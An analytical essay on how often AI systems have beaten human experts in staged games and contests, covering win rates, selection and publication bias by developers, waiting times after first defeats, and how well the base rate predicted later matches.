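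A system counts as a winner if it won more than half of its series. Different versions of a program count as one system, so DeepZenGo is grouped with Zen and AlphaGo has a single entry. Requiring only one series win would give the same 19 winners.

In this count, each of the 14 losing systems played one series, while the 19 winning systems played an average of 3.7. Counting by series gives winning systems much more weight, so the win rate is 72% instead of 58%. DeepStack accounts for 11 of the wins, and counting its experiment as one series would lower the raw rate by series to 68%.

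I think the count by system is the better starting point for predicting whether a new system will win its first match. It isn't a first-match win rate, though, because OpenAI Five and AlphaStar count as winners despite their defeats.

AI had won at least one series in nine of the 13 types of contest (Go, shogi, Arimaa, poker, Dota 2, StarCraft, Honor of Kings, dogfighting and curling), but none in hacking, drone racing, motorcycling or debating. This win rate of 69% depends on how the types are divided. Treating StarCraft and StarCraft II as separate games would add a type without a win and lower the rate to 64%. The rate for a fixed list of contests also can't fall over time, because a later defeat doesn't cancel a win.

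### The reigning best and ordinary rules

Seven series were against the reigning champion, the top-ranked player or opponents with a similar claim to be the best. AI won four of them, against Ke Jie, Satō, SumaiL and OG. It lost the other three, with Claudico in poker, Mayhem in hacking and the earlier bot against SumaiL. The count excludes Lee Sedol because Ke Jie held the top ranking when Lee played AlphaGo, although Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, called Lee the best player of the last decade. Including him would make the record five wins in eight.

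The stricter count also requires that nothing in the contest was removed or simplified to suit the machine. That excludes OG's defeat, because heroes were missing, and Mayhem's, because the software was simplified, which leaves three wins in five series. Two of the five were against SumaiL within days of each other, and OpenAI's bot probably read the game's data directly instead of looking at a screen. Without those two series, the record is two wins in three.

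There are too few cases to tell from the strict rates whether AI did worse against the best players than against other experts. An interval from 21% to 91% is too wide to rule out either answer.

### Simulated and physical contests

AI won 74% of simulated series and 43% of physical ones, but the intervals overlap a lot. All three physical wins came in curling. The two drone systems and Motobot each lost their only series. One of the four AI systems in physical contests won, compared with 18 of 29 in simulated contests.

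The difference is consistent with real-world sensing and limited practice making contests harder, but the sample is too small to establish this on its own. One more win in a physical contest would have raised the win rate for physical contests from 43% to 57%.

### Series that are not independent

The intervals above assume that the results are independent, but those of AlphaGo's four series clearly weren't. DeepMind developed every version, the versions had much in common, and the same one beat both Ke Jie and the team of five at one event. A weakness that all the versions shared could have affected every match.

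The four tests also involved versions of the program with different strengths. Google DeepMind (2017) shows Elo ratings of about 3100 for the version that beat Fan Hui, 3700 for the one that beat Lee and 4800 for the one that beat Ke Jie. A 600-point lead gives an expected score of 97%, so the program that played Lee was far stronger than the one that had played Fan five months earlier.

Treating the series as a group makes a large difference to the interval. If AI wins all n cases, Brown and colleagues' adjusted lower limit is:

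lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

If an AI wins every contest, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 40% after four independent wins and 2.5% after one. A single win therefore rules out almost no win rates. AlphaGo's record provides about as much evidence as somewhere between one and four independent wins.

The same adjustment can be made to the whole count. Let m be the typical number of series per system and ρ the correlation between results of the same system. If ρ is 0, two series by the same system are no more alike than any other two. If it is 1, a system always gets the same result. The number of independent series that would carry the same information is roughly:

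effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Because the systems played different numbers of series, m has to be an average that gives more weight to systems with more series. Here it is about 5.2. Comparing the variation within systems with the variation between them gives a ρ of about 0.41. The effective number of series is then 85 / (1 + 4.2 × 0.41), or about 31. The estimated win rate stays close to 72%, but the interval widens from 62–80% to about 54–85%.

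That is probably still too narrow, because this calculation groups only series by the same system, and different systems can share developers, methods and opponents. For example, DeepMind built both AlphaGo and AlphaStar, and four StarCraft programs lost to the same player on the same day.

Players can also carry what they learn from one series into the next. According to computer-go.info, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more. In 1995 two of three trainee professionals lost to the program HandTalk after giving it a 13-stone head start. They had each played it only once before. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur, gave HandTalk 20 stones and won, after playing it many times to look for weaknesses. His commercial copy may have been weaker than the tournament version, and this kind of learning became harder with programs from 2008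 onwards. But a program's record against newcomers still may not predict its record against someone who has studied it.

### From beginner to the top

A win rate doesn't show how long AI took to become good enough to win. AI Impacts estimated this for several games by finding when programs first played at the level of a human beginner and when they reached the level of the best human players.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Estimated time |
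|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years |

AI Impacts uses 2006 as the end date for chess, because that is when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, compared with 2851 for Kasparov, the highest-rated human. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts argues that winning the match didn't prove it was the stronger player overall. Using 1997 would shorten the estimate to 40 years. The start date is less certain, because it comes from a graph with no stated source. Another unsourced graph shows a program well above beginner level in about 1950.

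For Go, AI Impacts relies on a comparison between programs. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, or odds of about 8 to 1. If the earlier version had only an 11% chance of winning each game against Ke Jie, its odds were about 1 to 8. Under the Elo model, these odds multiply, so AlphaGo Zero would have had an even chance against him. AlphaGo Zero was therefore stronger than Ke Jie if the earlier version's chance was above 11%, which its 3–0 win makes very likely. The argument assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another, an assumption that failed in the attacks on KataGo.

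The StarCraft figure is the weakest. Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years, although 1998 to 2018 is 20 years. The start date is based partly on private discussions with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is AlphaStar's win over MaNa, which did not show superhuman play. For draughts, AI Impacts is sure only that the period was longer than 33 years.

AI Impacts (2020) estimates that image-classification programs needed only three years, rather than decades, to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. This range is narrower than beginner to champion, so it isn't directly comparable with the games.

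### From a first defeat to a first win

The wait was much shorter once developers were willing to test a program publicly against professionals. In heads-up no-limit poker, Libratus won 20 months after Claudico's defeat. OpenAI Five beat OG less than eight months after losing at The International. In drone racing, JPL lost to Ken Loo in October 2017, and Swift beat three champions between four and five years later, in 2022.

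These waits cover only the last part of a program's improvement. Claudico was already close to the best players when it lost, while the chess estimate starts with programs that played like beginners. Both sets of figures can therefore be right, but the shorter waits are the better guide for a forecaster who has just watched a close defeat.

The time to a win in Dota 2 depends on which win is counted. OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium privately in October 2018, about two months after The International, and it had beaten a team with four former professionals before its first defeat. Using its win over OG allows a fairer comparison with poker, where Libratus faced leading specialists. The time was also short in StarCraft, where AlphaStar's first wins came 14 months after Song beat four programs. However, AlphaStar came from a different developer and played StarCraft II instead of the original game.

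### Contests still unwon in 2020

Averaging only the completed waits would understate how long AI takes to win, because it leaves out contests that AI had lost and not yet won. At the end of 2020, AI still hadn't won a counted series in debating, motorcycling, drone racing or hacking. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the full wait is unknown but longer than the time observed so far.

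The Kaplan–Meier method uses this partial information to estimate the share of contests still unwon over time. At each win, it multiplies the current estimate by the fraction of the remaining contests that stayed unwon. A censored contest counts as remaining until its observation ends, then drops out without counting as a win.

| Contest | Months from first public defeat | Result | Contests remaining just before | Share still unwon |
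|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | 8 | Won | 7 | 6/7 = 86% |
| StarCraft | 14 | Won | 6 | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| Poker | 20 | Won | 5 | 71% × 4/5 = 57% |
| Debating | Over 22 | Censored | 4 | 57% |
| Motorcycling | Over 36 | Censored | 3 | 57% |
| Drone racing | Over 38 | Censored | 2 | 57% |
| Hacking | Over 52 | Censored | 1 | 57% |

By this estimate, AI had a 43% chance (95% interval 14% to 77%) of winning within 20 months of a first public defeat. This equals three contests in seven, because every censored contest had already lasted longer than the slowest win. The method would matter more if AI had first lost a contest shortly before the end of 2020. A first loss in November 2020, for example, would have added a month of evidence without counting as a long failure. The table omits the other contests AI won, such as Go and Arimaa, because AI had no earlier defeat in them within the period.

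The table can't give a median wait, because more than half of the contests were still unwon when it ended. Getting one requires an assumption about what happened next. The simplest is that the chance of a first win is the same every month. AI won three contests in a combined 190 months of waiting:

8 + 14 + 20 + 22 + 36 + 38 + 52 = 190

That is one win per 63 months, or an average wait of a little over five years. The median wait would be about 3.7 years, and the chance of a win in any one year would be about 17%. Averaging only the three completed waits gives 14 months, less than a quarter of the corrected average. With just three wins, the average could plausibly be from about two to 26 years.

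It may also be wrong to assume a constant chance of winning. All three wins came within 20 months, and the other four contests then went a combined 68 months without one. AI may have won the easier contests first. But even at a constant rate, a gap that long would happen about a third of the time. Drone racing eventually took longer than the three completed waits combined.

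## How the choice of contests biases the rate, and how well it predicts

AI won 72% of the counted series, but developers had a say in which series took place and which became public. Before a result appears, a developer has usually:

1. picked a game
2. tested its program in private
3. agreed on a date and rules with the opponent
4. decided whether to publish

Each step can raise the win rate. Suppose ten developers each start a program for a different contest, and four of the programs would beat a leading expert if an outsider set the date and rules.

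Suppose two developers decide that their games are too hard and give up. Two more see their programs lose in private tests and never challenge anyone. All four programs would have lost a public match. A fifth developer expects to lose, so it postpones its match by six months, trains its program for longer and wins. A sixth plays a private match, loses and tells nobody.

| Stage | Matches | AI wins | Win rate |
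|---|---|---|---|
| All ten programs play | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Two developers give up | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Two more never issue a challenge | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| One postpones and wins | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| One hides its defeat | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Someone who saw only the published results would think that AI always wins.

Real developers and organisers made similar choices. DARPA picked dogfighting because AI can learn a closed problem well, and OpenAI left 100 heroes out of its match against OG. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui secret for 110 days, so it could probably have kept a defeat secret too. The US Air Force and DARPA never named a winner of the 2023 X-62A dogfights.

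Nobody knows how many defeats developers have hidden. Adding 37 hidden defeats would lower the rate to 50%, since 61 / (85 + 37) = 0.5. That is a lot of staged series to hide, but adding only 17 would lower the rate to about 60%.

### Who set the date

If developers pick favourable dates, AI should do worse when someone else sets the date. It did.

| Who set the date | Series | AI wins | Win rate |
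|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 52 | 44 | 85% |
| An outside organiser | 24 | 11 | 46% |
| Unclear | 9 | 6 | 67% |

The outside events are the Arimaa challenge, the three shogi events, the Osaka Go tournament, Song Byung-gu's StarCraft games, DEF CON, The International in 2017 and 2018, the 2019 drone race and the AlphaDogfight final. The unclear cases are Cho Chikun's match and the eight less publicised Go series.

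Part of the gap between the outside rate and the developers' rate comes from how the contests are divided into series. Song's four wins on one day make up almost a third of AI's 13 defeats at outside events. Counting his games as one series, and the 2015 shogi event as another, raises the outside rate to 53%. Counting DeepStack's 11 wins as one win lowers the developers' rate to 81%. With both changes, the gap is still 28 percentage points.

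The events also attracted different programs. DeepMind never entered AlphaGo in an outside tournament, while several of the programs that did enter came from small teams. It is fairer to compare one program's results in both settings. OpenAI Five won five of the six series that OpenAI arranged and lost both of its games at The International. Four of those five wins came after The International, when the program had trained for longer. Choosing the date helps a developer because it can wait until its program is ready, as OpenAI could before playing OG but not before The International.

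Some bias remains even when an outside organizer sets the contest date, because developers can still decide whether to enter. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot had beaten five professionals in private before it played Dendi on stage in 2017.

### Does a forecaster need to correct for this?

There is a good argument for not adjusting the rate. By the time a forecaster hears about a match, the developer has already picked the game, run private tests and agreed to the rules. Past developers did the same, so the bias in the record also applies to the new case. In the invented example, a forecaster who hears that one of the six matches is about to take place should give AI an 83% chance of winning. The 40% figure would be much too low because it includes programs that never reached a match.

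This argument works for every step except publication. Once a developer has announced a match, it can't easily hide a defeat, so the forecaster needs a record of matches that the public knew about beforehand. In the example, the rate would be 83% in that record, compared with 100% in the published results.

In the real count, developers clearly disclosed at least 20 of the 85 series only after playing them. AI won 18 of the 20:

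| Series disclosed afterwards | AI wins |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 1 of 1 |
| OpenAI's one-on-one bot, before The International | 5 of 6 |
| OpenAI Five's private matches | 3 of 4 |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | 2 of 2 |
| ELF OpenGo | 4 of 4 |
| Pluribus | 3 of 3 |

Without these series, the rate falls from 72% to 66%. Leaving out DeepStack as well, because its developers reported those results in a paper, lowers it to 59%. A reasonable starting estimate for an announced match is therefore about 60% to 65%.

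It is harder to forecast whether AI will beat the best players of a game by 2030 when no developer has announced an attempt. Nobody may be working on the game, or a private test may already have gone badly. The 46% rate at outside events is a better guide here than 72%, but it is probably still too high because it covers only programs that developers were willing to enter.

### Contests after 2020

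Later contests, counted by the same rules, offer a test of the rate.

**Gran Turismo.** Sony raced four copies of its program Sophy against four leading drivers of the game Gran Turismo Sport. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) reports that Sophy's team lost 86–70 on 2 July 2021. In the last race, which counted double, one of its cars spun out after switching between two driving policies mid-turn. Sophy's team won the rematch 104–52 on 21 October, with the same drivers, cars and tracks.

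In March 2022 the French company NukkAI compared its program NooK with eight world champions at bridge. Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* explains that each side played against the same two robots, rather than against each other, over 800 deals in 80 sets. NooK won 67 of the sets, according to Analytics India Magazine.

NooK's result counts as one win, because the count also includes races that compared lap times. But it is a win at only part of bridge, since the organisers left out the bidding, in which players commit to how many rounds they will win. The poker researcher Noam Brown called bidding "the hardest part" (quoted in Vanian, 2022, *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*). According to *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024), there was still no known program that consistently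 beat top players at the full game.

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online games and reached third place on the site. The games were open play, so the result doesn't count.

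A stronger program, Ataraxos, later beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues spread the games over three weeks and paid Niemeijer extra for each win or draw, so he had time and a reason to look for weaknesses (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). A version for Barrage, a variant in which each player has eight pieces, won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

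In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. Meta AI reports that its program Cicero played 40 online games against 82 anonymous people, scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. In an independent test reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), Cicero won 20 of 24 games. Neither result counts, because the opponents were not named experts in a staged match.

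**Table tennis.** The robot in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) beat every beginner it played, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost to everyone better. Sony's robot Ace was much stronger. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players, whom Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) describes as training about 20 hours a week, but lost both matches against professionals. That December it won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

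Sony's accounts of Ace's matches in 2026 give different totals. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ace defeated eight of nine professionals that spring. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists nine sessions against eight players, one of whom played twice. Ace won at least one match in eight of the nine sessions, which may explain the first paper's count, but it won most of the matches in only six. It split one session evenly and won fewer matches than its opponent in two.

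| Date | Contest and AI system | Opponent | Result, AI first | Series won by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Gran Turismo: Sophy | Four leading drivers | 70–86 | 0 of 1 |
| October 2021 | Gran Turismo: Sophy | The same drivers | 104–52 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2022 | Bridge without bidding: NooK | Eight world champions | 67 of 80 sets | 1 of 1 |
| April 2022 | Stratego: DeepNash | Online players | 42 of 50 games | Not counted |
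| 2022 | Diplomacy: Cicero | 82 anonymous players | Over twice the average score | Not counted |
| By August 2025 | Stratego: Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 15–1, with 4 draws | 1 of 1 |
| By 2026 | Barrage Stratego: Ataraxos | Three top-ranked players | Four series wins | 4 of 4 |
| April 2025 | Table tennis: Ace | Two professionals | 0–2 in matches | 0 of 2 |
| December 2025 | Table tennis: Ace | Professionals | 1–1 in matches | 1 of 2 |
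| February–April 2026 | Table tennis: Ace | Eight professionals | Ahead in 6 of 9 sessions | 6 of 9 |
| Total | | | | 14 of 21 |

### How well the rate predicted

AI won 14 of the 21 later series, or 67%, close to the earlier 72%. The next table shows scores for several forecasts that someone could have made from the 2015–2020 record.

| Forecast for each series | AI wins expected | Brier score |
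|---|---|---|
| 74% if simulated, 44% if physical | 11.6 | 0.21 |
| 72%, the rate by series | 15.1 | 0.23 |
| 57%, the estimate by system | 12.0 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| 85%, the rate when developers set the date | 17.9 | 0.26 |

The 72% forecast did only slightly better than a coin toss. No single percentage could have done much better, because even 67%, the actual share of series AI won, scores 0.22. Separate rates for simulated and physical contests helped a little, because AI won seven of the eight simulated series but only seven of the 13 physical ones.

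The 85% forecast was the least accurate, although developers arranged all 21 series. One reason is that Sony published its early defeats. Another is that the 85% figure depended heavily on a few systems with long winning runs, such as DeepStack.

These scores deserve little weight, because 13 of the 21 series involved one robot, Ace. AI won seven of the other eight, and on those alone the earlier rate would look too low. Only four systems played, and two, Sophy and Ace, lost their first series against top players or professionals. This slightly favors the 57% estimate by system over the 72% rate by series for predicting a new system's first match, but four systems are too few to be sure.

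Including more contests hardly changes the rate. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), a program beat the top player of Fog of War chess, in which each side sees only part of the board, by 16 games to 4. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports wins of 189–67 and 32–18 over the two strongest human players of Generals.io, an online strategy game. Adding these three results and the later drone races, in which AI won six of nine series, gives AI 23 wins out of 33, or 70%. But researchers are more likely to write a paper about a new game if their program wins, so these additions have the same bias as the original count.

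### Defeats that became public late

Sony's two systems also show how publication can distort the time from a first defeat to a first win. Sophy won 111 days after its first defeat. Ace lost to professionals in April 2025 and won a professional match about eight months later. Both took well under 20 months, and the earlier estimate of AI's chance of winning within 20 months was 43%.

However, a forecaster couldn't have used that estimate, because nobody outside the teams knew about the defeats. Sony unveiled Sophy in February 2022, after the successful rematch (Sony AI, 2022). The study that described Ace's defeats came out in April 2026, and the team had made it a goal to beat a professional by then. If developers tend to reveal a defeat only after reversing it, the published record will contain too many short waits between defeat and victory. Contests in which a developer lost and gave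 up may never appear.

Ace's 2026 results also call for caution because five of its nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires, though Sony says they followed the official rules. Ace came out ahead in four of those five and in two of the four sessions with outside umpires. The sample is too small to show that umpires mattered, and the opponents differed.

### A test with ordinary people as the baseline

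ARC-AGI-3, a test using unfamiliar game-like environments, is close to a narrow contest but doesn't fit the count. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that at launch humans could solve every environment and leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

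The test's human baseline is ordinary people, so even a perfect score isn't a win over experts. Astra is also a general-purpose model, whereas developers built or trained each system in the count for a particular contest, often over several years. The test is closer to the 2016 survey's question about matching a novice at any new game than to AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol.

General-purpose models could also change which contests get recorded. Building AlphaGo took a large team, so DeepMind had to choose its games carefully. If anyone can try an existing model on a new game in an afternoon, outsiders will run many more of the tests, and developers will have less control over which results people see. The win rate of specially built programs may then be a poor guide to how often general-purpose models will beat experts.

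### Where the rate doesn't apply

Most professional work has neither fixed rules nor a clear score. A lawyer or an engineer often has to work out what the client needs before starting, and people may disagree for years about whether the result was good. AI's 61 wins in 85 series therefore don't establish that it has a 72% chance of outperforming an expert at a job like that, nor do they show that it would do the job badly.

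Even in a game, the score may not measure the skill that people care about. Players value Diplomacy for its negotiation, but Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won mainly through strategy. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, some of which could send messages. The most useful kind of messaging added about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. In games against humans, Cicero was less persuasive and less deceptive than its opponents, who could reliably identify it. A forecaster who inferred diplomatic skill from its victories would have been wrong.

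Real combat is also very different from the AlphaDogfight matches, because an enemy can hide, send more aircraft or refuse to fight. AI's two wins in those matches are very weak evidence of how often it would win in real combat.

### Erdil's objection to extrapolation

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, makes a broader objection in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), which compares two ways of forecasting AI. One extends past performance into the future. The other starts from how hard a task is, judged by the computing power the human brain uses, the available training data and how difficult it is to tell a program whether it has succeeded.

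Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. Go was such a task in 2012, and extending the trend gave roughly the right date for AlphaGo. He thinks extrapolation fails for tasks that AI can barely do. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, so nobody could have predicted progress in those areas by extending its entries.

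The ARC-AGI-3 results support him. Scores were below 1% in March 2026, and a linear extrapolation would have put 70% many years away, but AI systems reached it in eight months.

A base rate, like a trend, depends on which contests developers choose to hold. They rarely challenge an expert until their program plays reasonably well, so nearly all the counted series involve tasks that AI could already do. The rate therefore gives almost no information about tasks that AI can't yet attempt.

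Erdil's alternative has problems of its own. He estimates the chance of human-level AI by 2030 from the computing power needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's. His upper limit is 10^45 operations, and he puts the total spent so far at between 10^26 and 10^30. If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three more powers of ten. Starting from 10^30, there are 15 left, so:

chance of success = 3 / 15 = 20%

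He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power. The calculation assumes each tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. There are no past cases to test that assumption against, whereas anyone can check a 72% forecast against the next 20 matches.

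Erdil's approach is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will reach human level at tasks than the dates. He expects AI to reach human level first where it has more data than people do and where evolution has given people less of an advantage. This fits most of the record. AI beat the best Go players years before it beat professionals at table tennis, which depends on perception and movement that evolution has refined for far longer. Better practice data also helped in table tennis, where Ace improved mostly through retraining with more realistic simulations and shots from its own matches. Hacking is again an exception, because people beat Mayhem even though evolution never prepared them for hacking.
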